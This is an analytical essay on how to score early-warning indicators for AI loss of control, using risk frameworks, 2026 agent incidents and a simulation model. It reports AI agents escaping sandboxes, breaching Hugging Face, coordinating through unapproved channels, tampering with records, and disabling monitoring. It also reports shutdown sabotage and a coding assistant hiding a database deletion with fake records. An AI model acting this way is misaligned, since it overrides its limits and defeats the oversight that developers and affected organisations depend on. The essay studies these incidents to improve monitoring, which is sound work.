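*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI developers adopt "key risk indicators", as other high-risk industries do. These are measurable proxies for a risk, such as a model's score on a set of tasks. Each indicator has a threshold, and if a model crosses it, the developer must have safeguards of matching strength in place or halt development.

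A fictional example uses Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. If a model scores 60%, the developer must protect it from theft at "security level 3" to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. This is the most complete of the indicators, with a threshold, an event and a one-year window.

The 60% threshold has no error rate, but the 1% limit implies a high false-alarm rate. If the safeguards work, the damage the threshold warns of follows fewer than one in 100 yearly alarms, so more than 99% of the alarms count as false even if 60% is exactly the right threshold. The limit would also be hard to verify, because by the rule of three that would take about 300 independent years above the threshold without such damage.

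Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts to choose a threshold. The experts could say, for example, which task a model would have to complete to add 10 percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company. This ties the test score to a real-world risk, but the threshold is only as good as the experts' judgement, and the researchers concede that quantifying the link between capabilities and risks is still difficult.

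Few developers publish numerical thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 developers' safety policies against 65 criteria based on the same scheme. Eight of the 12 scored 10% or less on whether their thresholds for risk indicators were quantitative. Most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining how much uplift counted as meaningful. xAI defined a misuse threshold as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but set no tolerance for loss of control.

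Three of the reviewers had helped write the scheme they graded against, so the low overall scores (the median was 18%) partly show how far developers' approaches differ from that scheme. The reviewers also graded only published commitments. A developer may use numbers internally that it doesn't publish, but outsiders can't score an indicator without knowing its threshold.

OpenAI is a partial exception. One of its thresholds for AI self-improvement is met when a generation's worth of progress, such as that from its o1 model to o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and this pace lasts for "several months". At five times the 2024 pace, AI would progress as much during a three-month wait to confirm the signal as it would in 15 months at the old one, so lead time is counted from the end of the wait.

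### Warning levels set in words

The seven loss-of-control indicators from the Institute for Security and Technology are kinds of behaviour, and most would need further definition before they could be measured. Unauthorised resource acquisition is one of the easier ones to measure, because it may show up as unusual permission requests or unexpected network connections. Resistance to shutdown can also be measured. In a Palisade Research experiment cited by the institute, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions reduced the sabotage for some models, so a threshold for this rate would be meaningful only if the wording of the test stayed the same.

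The institute's warning levels combine such observations, but the same incident can fit two levels. In 2025, an AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions to change nothing, generated over 4,000 fake user records to hide the deletion, and gave false information that delayed the recovery. This fits level 2 because it was an isolated incident in a deployed product. But the conditions for level 4 are widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. The institute links the case to three indicators (deception, self-preservation and scheming), and it also involved concealment and harm. The incident therefore reached level 4 if any one condition is enough, but not if all four are necessary, because it wasn't widespread.

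The levels also have no rule for when old observations expire. Level 0 requires that nobody has observed any of the behaviours, even in research, so the reading cannot return to 0 unless earlier findings stop counting. If level 1 counted as an alarm, the alarm would be permanent and the false-alarm rate would be 100% from then on. The number of incidents will tend to grow as companies use more AI and more people look for problems, whether or not the systems become more dangerous.

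### Incidents that call for an international response

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, devised eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international coordination and tested them on ten incidents. Five qualified for escalation, two fell into a lower "alert" category and three were discarded. The loss-of-control case, in which an autonomous agent was strategically misaligned, qualified only for an alert, although loss of developer control is one of the triggers for immediate escalation.

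These results don't give a hit rate, because there was no independent list of which incidents deserved escalation. They don't give a false-alarm rate either, because the researchers chose incidents to cover serious kinds of risk and included no sample of ordinary ones. Two of the five escalations also depended on judgement. The rule requires a severity of at least 4 out of 5. The deepfake and psychological-harm cases scored no higher than 3 in any category, but Gomez and colleagues escalated them because of the combined harm.

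The criteria include a time window that groups past incidents with the same cause, so that several small ones can together trigger a response. Unlike a warning window, it doesn't specify how soon a larger event should follow.

Existing laws often define incidents by the harm they cause. Under California's Senate Bill 53, for example, the unauthorised removal of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. A signal defined this way can't warn of that harm. Gomez and colleagues recommend immediate escalation in a few cases where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its consequences. They compare this to the rule that countries must report any case of smallpox to the World Health Organization.

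For harms that never stop, such as psychological harm from chatbots, they propose an alarm when the rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally. Banks already raise a similar alarm when fraud losses exceed a set tolerance. The same approach could stop the loss-of-control levels from signalling permanently. An institute could compare unauthorised actions per 100,000 tasks with the previous year's rate. Measuring per task would also adjust for growing use.

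### Alert thresholds and safety buffers

Two current texts in effect require lead time, though neither uses the term. The first is Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026). It defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It also provides for "alert thresholds", which should flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The "safety buffer" is the margin between the alert threshold and the critical level.

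The size of the buffer depends on the pace of progress. Suppose the critical level is a test score of 80%, scores rise by three points a month, and the next assessment is in six months. The alert threshold can be no higher than 62%, or 50% if safeguards then take another four months to prepare. If progress accelerates to five points a month, a model just below 50% will reach 80% at about the time of the next assessment, leaving no time to prepare safeguards. The threshold would have to drop to 30%.

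Google says it may test more often or adjust the thresholds if progress speeds up. But its definition covers only the wait until the next assessment, not response time. For risks that begin with a public release, the company can compensate by delaying the release until safeguards are ready. Delaying release wouldn't necessarily help with loss of control, which Campos and colleagues point out could happen during training.

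The framework describes alert thresholds only for critical levels. The level most relevant to loss of control is a lower "tracked" one, at which Google could no longer rule out a model significantly undermining human control. Google tests how close its models are to that level, but the framework sets no alert threshold for it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* had two critical levels for the reasoning abilities involved. It also tied a specific alert threshold to a set of evaluations, whereas the current version allows the threshold to draw on expert assessments and other information. This change may improve individual decisions, but it makes it harder to establish later whether a model reached the threshold.

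Google may also raise an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the model still seems far from the critical level. That may be sensible, but the original alarm has to stay in the record. If developers could erase an alarm each time they raised a threshold, their indicators would never show a false alarm.

The second text is the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). For each systemic risk for which it has defined tiers, a developer must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

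These forecasts can be scored once the dates have passed. If a developer gives date ranges with 80% confidence, about 80% of them should contain the actual date. The code requires a version number, a date and a changelog for every update, so the EU's AI Office can compare old forecasts with what happened. Combining developers' results would be difficult, though, if their tiers differ.

The code also calls for developers to describe the safeguards they would need at each tier, but the passage on timelines doesn't call for an estimate of how long those safeguards would take to put in place. A forecast that a model will exceed a tier in nine months leaves enough time for safeguards that take three months, but not for ones that take a year.

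The table compares the indicators.

| Indicator | Threshold | Target event | Window | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cybench example** | 60% of tasks | $500 million in damage | One year | None, only a 1% limit on risk |
| **Loss-of-control warning levels** | Described in words | Level 5, described in words | None | None |
| **International escalation criteria** | Partly numerical | Incident that needs coordination between countries | Only for grouping past incidents | None |
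| **Google's alert thresholds** | Required, but no values given | Model reaches a critical level | Until the next assessment | None |
| **EU timeline estimates** | Not needed for a forecast | Model exceeds the highest tier reached so far | Set by the developer's forecast | None, but uncertainties required |

### Early and late alarms in a causal chain

These indicators measure different stages of the path to harm, which affects their scores even if all of them work perfectly. Suppose loss of control happens in four steps. A model becomes able to break out of a restricted environment, it does so in ordinary use, it establishes itself on computers its developer doesn't control, and finally nobody can stop it, which is the target event. Suppose also that each step leads to the next half the time, six months later.

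| Alarm at | Lead time | Alarms followed by the event | False alarms per event | Useful hit rate, 9-month response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Step 1** | 18 months | 12.5% | 7 | 100% |
| **Step 2** | 12 months | 25% | 3 | 100% |
| **Step 3** | 6 months | 50% | 1 | 0% |

This assumes that every event passes through all the steps in order, that someone detects each step immediately, and that nobody intervenes. It also assumes that the chance of the next step is one half, whatever happened before.

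Capability tests such as Google's belong at step 1. "Canaries", milestones that experts choose as early signs of a major advance, would also belong there. The higher warning levels from the Institute for Security and Technology depend on incidents in deployed products, which puts them at step 2 or later. Ranking all of these by false-alarm ratio would favour the later indicators simply because they are later.

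By the break-even rule, an alarm at step 1 justifies a precaution only if a miss is more than seven times as bad as a false alarm. At step 3, a miss has to be only slightly worse. A developer could therefore respond to the first alarm with minor precautions, such as closer monitoring, and save drastic ones, such as shutting down its models, for the third. But this works only if the drastic precautions take less than six months.

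The warning window has to be at least as long as the time between the alarm and the event at the end of the chain. With a 12-month window, every alarm at step 1 counts as false because the event comes 18 months later. The hit rate drops from 100% to 0%, although the indicator hasn't changed.

Irregular timing lowers the useful hit rate of later alarms most. Suppose each gap is equally likely to be one month or 11 months, so the average is still six. For a response that takes six months, the useful hit rate of an alarm at step 3 falls from 100% to 50%. For an alarm at step 1, it falls only to 87.5%, because a single long gap at any later step leaves enough time to respond.

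The assumption that every step has the same chance is harder to check. Suppose instead that half of the models that reach step 1 take every later step, while the rest stop at step 1. The event then follows 50% of alarms at step 1, instead of 12.5%. An analyst who had seen only the first two steps couldn't tell the two cases apart, because half of the models reach step 2 in both. Lesser events, such as the AI incidents of 2026, may help estimate the chances of the earlier steps. Without evidence about the later steps, the analyst can conclude only that the event follows between 0% and 50% of alarms at step 1.

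### The date measured and the date published

Lead time also depends on who receives the signal. Suppose a developer measures an alarming result on 1 March, tells the government on 1 May and publishes it on 1 July, and the target event happens on 1 September. The developer has six months' warning, the government four and the public two. If each needs three months to respond, only the developer and the government have enough time.

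An analyst who recorded only the publication date would conclude that the indicator gives two months' warning, although most of the delay came from reporting. If the event had happened on 1 June, an analyst who recorded only the measurement date would conclude that the indicator gives three months' warning, although the public would have had none.

Google says it aims to inform the appropriate government authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. This commitment has no deadline and doesn't apply when a model reaches only an alert threshold. Google may therefore get an early warning and not tell the government until the model has reached the critical level.

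The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires developers to give the AI Office access to their safety frameworks, including the forecasts, within five business days of confirming them. But the forecasts may already be out of date, because the code requires a review only every 12 months unless a developer has reason to think that its framework has become inadequate or that it isn't following the framework. Evidence from models already in use might arrive sooner. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the AI Office and the code's signatories discussed in July how information on real-world use could support monitoring.

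Developers may also publish results only for models they release. The record would then leave out any model they withheld because its results were alarming, and an indicator that correctly identified those models would get no credit for it.

### A specification for one indicator

The unit of observation can change an indicator's score as much as the threshold does. Suppose a developer runs four models, the indicator signals for all of them from July, and one of the models escapes the developer's control on 1 December. Counting by model gives one hit and three false alarms, while counting by developer gives one hit and no false alarms. Counting by month with a six-month window gives signals in five of the six months before the escape. An official deciding which model to shut down needs the count by model, and one deciding which developer to inspect needs the count by developer.

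The specification below turns unauthorised resource acquisition into an indicator that inspectors could use. Its numbers are only examples, and an analyst would need trial data to choose better ones.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| **Indicator** | Confirmed cases, per 100,000 tasks given to AI agents, in which an agent obtains access, money or computing power without authorisation |
| **Target event** | An AI system keeps operating for more than 24 hours after its developer first tries to stop it; the date of the event is the date of that first attempt |
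| **Unit of observation** | One developer in one calendar month, including its unreleased models |
| **Threshold** | More than five cases per 100,000 tasks, fixed in writing before the first month; any later threshold gets a separate score |
| **Warning window** | 12 months from the date of measurement |
| **Response time** | Three months, to restrict the agents' permissions and set up independent monitoring |
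| **Expected error rate** | Signals in no more than 5% of quiet developer-months |
| **Dates recorded** | When the developer measured the result, when it told the government and when it published the result |
| **Other records** | How the developer looked for cases, and what it did after each signal |

The target event is only a proxy for permanent loss of control, since people may still regain control after 24 hours. An indicator's good score on the target event applies to permanent loss only if both develop in the same way.

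The record of how developers looked for cases is needed because better monitoring finds more cases. A developer that doubled its detection rate could cross the threshold even if its agents behaved the same as before. Small developers would need a different threshold, because at 10,000 tasks a month a single case is a rate of ten per 100,000.

Under these rules, nobody can call a signal measured on 31 January 2027 a false alarm until 31 January 2028. If a target event happens on 15 March 2027, the signal is a hit, but it came too late for a response that takes three months. If the event instead happens on 15 June and the developer didn't publish the result until April, the developer had enough time to respond, but anyone who had to wait for publication did not.

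## Scoring AI indicators on events that have happened

In 2026, developers disclosed a series of incidents in which their AI agents acted on outside computer systems without permission. These incidents can serve as surrogates for loss of control, but a back-test on them is only an illustration because few have exact dates, one was far more severe than the rest, and nobody had fixed an indicator and a threshold beforehand.

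### The incidents of 2026

The most severe event was the breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment, broke into Hugging Face on 11 July and stayed active there until 13 July. They ran code on its production systems and downloaded private data and source code.

Other incidents became public later. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* reports that an OpenAI agent gained access to Australia's Medicare statistics portal on 18 June. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) relays a New York Times report of at least four more OpenAI incidents. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations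 during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

| Incident | Happened | Developer noticed | Public learned | Delay to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic models breach three organisations** | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | 3 to 4 months |
| **OpenAI agent tries to enter a government site** | May | Date unknown | 23 September | 4 to 5 months |
| **OpenAI agents use other people's Hugging Face accounts** | 26 May | Partly, at about the time | August | 2 to 3 months |
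| **OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal** | 18 June | By mid-September | By 24 September | 14 weeks |
| **OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face** | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (breach), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | 5 or 10 days |
| **OpenAI agent contacts an outside chatbot** | 20 September | Within minutes | By 25 September | 5 days |

An analyst who scored an indicator at the end of June would have counted April, May and June as quiet months, although all three contained incidents that nobody outside the companies knew about.

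The delays look much shorter for the later incidents, but this doesn't show that reporting improved. A list drawn up in the autumn includes only the September incidents that were reported quickly, because one reported four months later would not be public until January.

The list also depends on how the target event is defined. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* explains that OpenAI's agents got around restrictions, while Anthropic, Google and Meta traced their incidents to test environments that they or their contractors had mistakenly left connected to the internet. If the target event is an agent getting past a restriction, the incidents at those three companies do not belong on the list.

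Some incidents also share a cause. Meta's incident happened during a test run by an outside firm, Irregular. OpenAI reports that one of its models gained access to an outside site from an Irregular test environment, and that Irregular told it of related incidents there involving other developers. An indicator that signalled before all of these incidents should be credited with only one success, as with currency crises that share a common shock.

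### Lead times for insiders and for the public

The Hugging Face breach is the best documented, so its lead times are the easiest to calculate. The lead times in the table end on 11 July, when the agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's systems.

| Reading | Date | Insider lead time | Public lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI treats a model as "High" in cybersecurity** | 5 February | At least 156 days | 156 days |
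| **OpenAI staff see agents using the internet without permission** | About 26 May | About 46 days | None |
| **METR reports cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol** | June | At least 11 to 40 days | 11 to 40 days |
| **OpenAI pauses a long-running model after it evades restrictions** | Before late June | Probably more than 12 days | None |
| **Security alert during the cybersecurity test** | 27 June | 14 days | None |
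| **Second alert, which leads to the discovery of a compromised server** | 5 July | 6 days | None |

The public had two of these readings before the breach, but neither was specific enough to give Hugging Face a reason to expect an attack in July. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) rated the model "High", meaning that the company was treating it as capable of serious cyberattacks. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on its tests. GPT-5.6 Sol later took part in the breach, but an unreleased research model did most of the damage.

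Insiders had more specific warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the company's technical report, in which OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. On 27 June, staff investigated an alert and traced it to the cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal server. Staff took the server offline, blocked the weaknesses they had found and let the tests resume on 7 July. Agents had regained internet access by 8 July.

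The insider lead times of 14 and 6 days were long enough to stop the tests, since OpenAI stopped them on 20 July, the same day it recognised the problem. If the response time is one day, the useful hit rate for insiders is 100% for this single event. The breach still happened because the staff who saw the signals didn't understand their importance. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know how significant the agents' communication with one another was. A realistic response time would include the time an alert takes to reach someone who understands it and has the authority to stop the test.

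The incidents with the long-running model show that a signal may end before the event it should have warned of. The model could work on a problem for very long periods, and in one case it got around restrictions to post its results on a public website. OpenAI paused internal access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. It described this in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, nine days after the breach began. The company had restored access "several weeks" before publication, which suggests late June at the latest.

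An official who treated the pause as an alarm and restored access as the all-clear would therefore have seen no alarm on 11 July. The same article reports no serious evasion of safeguards since access resumed. That may well be true of the model's internal use, but the breach came from separate cybersecurity tests, and an indicator that covers only one kind of use can't warn of an event that starts in another.

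Hugging Face detected the breach before OpenAI, the developer of the agents behind it. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. It didn't connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July.

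Hugging Face seems to have been unusually good at detecting intrusions. India's cybersecurity agency found that none of the affected organisations in India had detected the agents on its own, according to Yeni Şafak's *India’s cybersecurity agency says AI agents breached its computer systems*. Such organisations can respond only after the developer tells them. Australia waited almost three months for OpenAI to report the Medicare incident.

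Outsiders can sometimes find evidence without a developer's help. Researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Even the simplest outbreak-detection algorithm would have flagged such a jump, but only if someone had been monitoring a nearly abandoned website.

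### New monitors and old incidents

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning. It estimates that its current system would have caught the initial activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Under the new rules, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, so a day's lead time would be ample.

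This estimate is a back-test on an event the designers already knew about, and the company improved its methods for finding such behaviour with hindsight. Catching the incident that prompted the monitor's expansion is weak evidence that it will catch the next one, though it may still be very good. Scoring the monitor would also require its false-alarm rate on ordinary work, where frequent pauses would be disruptive.

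The September incident tests the indicators on a later event. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the company detected the agent's behaviour within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before people intervened. No court has tested the allegation. If it is correct, detection was much faster than in July, but the response still took several times longer than the 30 minutes the new rules allow.

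### Signals that no incident followed

The lead-time table contains only readings that came before a breach, because those are the ones people looked for. Scoring indicators this way repeats the prosecutor's fallacy. A fair test would also include the alerts, pauses and reports of cheating that were not followed by an incident.

OpenAI has described the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, but hasn't published how many similar alerts its staff received that spring and closed as harmless, so the false-alarm ratio can't be calculated from the public record. It would be zero if those two were the only alerts, but 99% if they were the only hits among 200.

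The count for cheating depends on the threshold. OpenAI says all current frontier models exploit flaws in their tests to some extent, so an indicator that signals whenever a model cheats would always signal. A threshold for how often or how seriously a model cheats might work better, but it would have to be based on earlier models, and nobody set one before July.

The choice of measure also matters. OpenAI retrospectively measured how often agents communicated without authorisation during one of the training runs behind the research model. The overall rate stayed roughly constant, while the rate of more serious cases rose sharply. An analyst tracking the overall rate would have seen nothing unusual, but one tracking the more serious cases might have raised an alarm. Someone choosing between the two measures after the breach will naturally choose the rate of more serious cases, so its apparent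 success is partly a result of selection.

Even with a full list of alarms, scoring is difficult because the number of incidents is uncertain and may be large. California alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents by mid-November but had told investigators of more than 80. The higher count is of reported cases, which weren't necessarily all successful attacks. For illustration, the table shows how often an alarm raised at a random moment would be followed by at least one incident if 27 or 80 incidents were spread randomly over a year.

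| Incidents in the year | Incident within 7 days | Incident within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| **27** | 40% | 89% |
| **80** | 78% | 99.9% |

With a 30-day window, a worthless indicator would look almost perfect. With a seven-day window, its false-alarm ratio would be 60% on the public count and 22% on the count California alleges, for the same alarms. The real incidents probably came in clusters, which would raise these ratios, but the public record doesn't show by how much.

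Counting only severe incidents restores the quiet periods but leaves almost no events to score. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face breach was still the most severe incident OpenAI had found, though OpenAI's review of about 50 petabytes of data could take months. Even if an indicator was chosen beforehand and gave warning of the only event, the lower limit on its hit rate would be 5%.

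Researchers with access to the companies' records could fill some of the gaps. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to search training data to see how often similar incidents occurred. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators. One of them, Apollo Research, will have access to behaviours flagged by OpenAI's monitoring and to records of interventions, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If Apollo published the number of flags by month and severity, analysts could calculate a false-alarm ratio for the first time.

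### Cybersecurity thresholds

Analysts can also use capability thresholds as surrogate events. A developer usually defines the threshold before a model reaches it and publishes the date of its decision, so these events are better dated than most incidents.

OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026. It named GPT-6 Astra its first "Critical" model on 1 September (*Path to Astra*, 2026). If the first designation is the signal and the second is the target event, the lead time is 208 days, or almost seven months. That would have been enough time to prepare a safeguard for the Critical level that took five months, but not one that took nine.

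This signal is a hit with a 12-month window but a false alarm with a six-month window, which would have closed on 5 August. Two days later, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra would reach the Critical level, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).

The hit itself proves little. Critical is a higher level on the same scale as High, so a model whose abilities grow gradually has to pass High first, and a High designation would come before every Critical one even if the company's tests were poor. The lead time is more informative, but there is only one. If the next such interval comes from the same distribution, it has a 50% chance of being shorter than this one.

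OpenAI also decides both dates. It applied the High designation as a precaution, without being certain that the model had reached that level. A more cautious company would have designated a model earlier and a less cautious one later, which would change the lead time without any change in the models. The Critical designation may have come after the dangerous capabilities did, since OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face 52 days earlier. An outside evaluator who applied the same test to every model would provide more reliable dates.

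The High designation is also not much of a warning of the July breach, although it came 156 days earlier. Once a company's models are at the High level, the signal stays on, so it would have been on before any incident from February onwards.

### Was the biology designation a false alarm?

In July 2025, ChatGPT agent became the first model that OpenAI treated as High capability in biology. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches this level if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI said it did not have definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but applied the level as a precaution.

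That summer, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI and the internet or with the internet alone on laboratory tasks that represented steps in producing a virus (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not significant.

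This trial is the most direct evidence on the designation. It suggests that AI gave novices at most a modest advantage at the time, but it was too small to rule out an important effect. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, and a 6-point improvement would almost double the success rate. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling from 6.6%. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers' pooled estimate is that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

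The trial also used a different baseline from OpenAI's threshold. The framework compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while the trial's comparison group had the internet of 2025, so the effect of AI relative to 2021 could be larger than the effect measured in the trial. The trial tested models from mid-2025, so it can't show whether the designation was an early warning about their successors.

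Whether the designation was a false alarm therefore depends on the target event. If the event is AI substantially helping novices in mid-2025, the trial makes a false alarm more likely but not certain. If the event is a later model reaching that level, it depends on the length of the window. If the event is a biological attack, a year without one is weak evidence of a false alarm, because attacks are rare and the safeguards that followed the designation may have prevented one.

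The designation could also have been a sensible decision that turned out to be unnecessary. By the break-even rule, if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, precautions are worth taking whenever the chance of real danger is above 5%, so most correct decisions to take precautions could end in false alarms.

### From escaped agents to loss of control

California's attorney general describes the 80 incidents as losses of control, but in every incident in the table, people still had a way to regain it. These incidents are surrogates for the target event, so their value for scoring an indicator depends on whether the indicator would respond to both for the same reason.

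OpenAI calls the July breach a "warning shot" because agents worked around technical controls, cooperated through unapproved channels and took dangerous actions that no human had directed. A loss of control might well begin the same way. *Q&A* (2026), an interview with researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes loss of control as a gradual process. If that is right, incidents like the breach are early stages of that process, and indicators that respond to them should also respond before something worse happens.

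The behaviour also involved many agents. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. They came from two models.

However, the same investigation gives reasons to doubt that an indicator's score would transfer. The agents were trying to pass a test. Many had impossible tasks, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Some gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the others, which systems trying to keep themselves running would be unlikely to do. Activity fell sharply once many of the runs had ended, before OpenAI knew about the breach. A system trying to escape human control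 permanently might behave very differently and wouldn't stop when its task ended.

The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. In later experiments, giving the models the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products could make them more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems. An indicator that measures the share of impossible tasks could predict incidents like this one well and still be useless as a warning of loss of control in ordinary use.

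Concealment is the most serious obstacle to transfer. The agents were remarkably open in their written reasoning, even about deception. At least 20% showed an interest in tampering with the records of their actions, but in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. A monitor that reads such reasoning would score well on this incident but could fail completely against a system that hid its intentions from people. A higher score on the open cases would then create more false confidence.

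In October, OpenAI reported that agents in internal use were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to California's complaint as described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If agents can do this, an indicator may give the fewest warnings just before the worst events. Developers could reduce this risk by treating missing data or a sudden drop in alerts as a warning sign.

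Another objection is that the incidents reveal more about companies than about AI. Loris Degioanni of the security company Sysdig told Live Science that people always supply an agent's tasks, credentials and tools. California's attorney general blames a culture at OpenAI that puts growth ahead of safety. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes the company's reply that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. If careless testing caused the incidents, indicators of careless testing would have predicted them best. Such indicators would still be relevant to loss of control, since a dangerous model would be more likely to escape from a careless developer, but they would miss a model that escaped from a careful one.

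The incidents are therefore evidence mainly about the early steps towards loss of control. They show that agents can get past restrictions and that developers may take days or months to notice, so they are a reasonable test of indicators of unauthorised access and of response speed. They provide almost no evidence about the last step, which is whether an escaped system would resist attempts to stop it.

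The shutdown after the breach shows that that last event would need a careful definition. In the example specification, the target event is an AI system running for more than 24 hours after the first attempt to stop it. OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July, reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down by 23 July, and shut down one more version that it found on 29 July. Read literally, the definition might count this as a target event, although OpenAI describes no attempt by the models to prevent the shutdown. To avoid counting a slow shutdown as loss of control, the definition would have to require that the system did something to keep itself running.

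## Scoring AI indicators on simulated futures, planted failures and expert estimates

No AI incident has ended in a complete loss of control, so analysts can't score indicators against real cases of it. They can simulate futures in which people lose control of AI. They can also plant faults in AI models and check whether an audit finds them, or ask experts how much a given indicator reading would change their forecasts.

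### A simulated contest over AI development

In 2026, the research group EleutherAI published a mathematical model as a first step towards an early-warning system for loss of control. The model divides the AI labour used to build new AI systems into two pools. Cooperative labour tends to produce successors that support human oversight, while uncooperative labour tends to produce ones that are harder to oversee and correct.

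The uncooperative pool grows in two ways. Human developers and cooperative AI systems create some uncooperative behaviour by accident, which the model calls leakage, and uncooperative systems pass their own traits on. Developers detect and fix part of both. In simplified form,

new uncooperative labour = (1 − *F*) × (leakage + self-propagation),

where *F* is the share of misbehaviour that developers have learned to fix. The central estimate of *F* is about 28%, so 72% gets through.

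The model measures progress by the amount of AI labour relative to human labour, not by calendar time. At parity, when the two kinds of labour are equal, removing the AI labour would roughly halve the pace of AI development.

The indicator is observed misbehaviour, which is the true uncooperative share multiplied by the fraction of it that monitoring covers. EleutherAI puts today's observed rate at about 2.5%, using OpenAI's figures on deception and Google DeepMind's tests for sabotage. It assumes that monitoring covers half of misbehaviour, so the true share would be 5%. Coverage is *m* / (*m* + *e*), where *m* is the accumulated stock of monitoring methods and *e* is the stock of ways to escape them. If *e* tripled while *m* stayed the same, coverage would fall from 50% to 25%. The true share could then double to 10% while the observed rate stayed at 2.5%.

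With the central estimates, the uncooperative share eventually settles at about 25%. Because the estimates are so uncertain, EleutherAI also drew 900 random combinations of seven parameters and simulated the future for each. It counted a simulated world as ending well if the uncooperative share finished below 10%, which happened in 35% of the simulations.

### Converting the results into hit rates

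The simplest warning rule is to raise an alarm if observed misbehaviour at parity is above today's level. EleutherAI also applied the rule at a later point, when AI labour is five times human labour. The first two rows of the table are results EleutherAI reported. The other rows are calculated from its rounded figures, so their false-alarm rates could be about five percentage points too high or too low.

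| | Reading at parity | Reading at five times human labour |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of ending well after an alarm** | 29% | 22% |
| **Chance of ending well after no alarm** | 60% | 79% |
| **Worlds with an alarm** | 81% | 77% |
| **Hit rate, by worlds** | 88% | 93% |
| **False-alarm rate** | 67% | 49% |
| **Noise-to-signal ratio** | 0.76 | 0.52 |

The conversion starts with *s*, the share of worlds that have an alarm. Of the worlds with an alarm, 29% end well, compared with 60% of those without one and 35% overall, so 0.29*s* + 0.60(1 − *s*) = 0.35 and *s* is about 81%. Of the alarms, 71% come before a bad ending, so hits make up 57% of all worlds. Since 65% of all worlds end badly, the hit rate is 57 / 65, or 88%. False alarms make up 23% of all worlds and 35% of all worlds end well, which gives a false-alarm rate of 67%.

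The 88% hit rate is only 7 percentage points better than chance, because an alarm that went off at random in 81% of worlds would catch about 81% of the bad ones. The later reading is clearly better because it produced more hits with fewer alarms.

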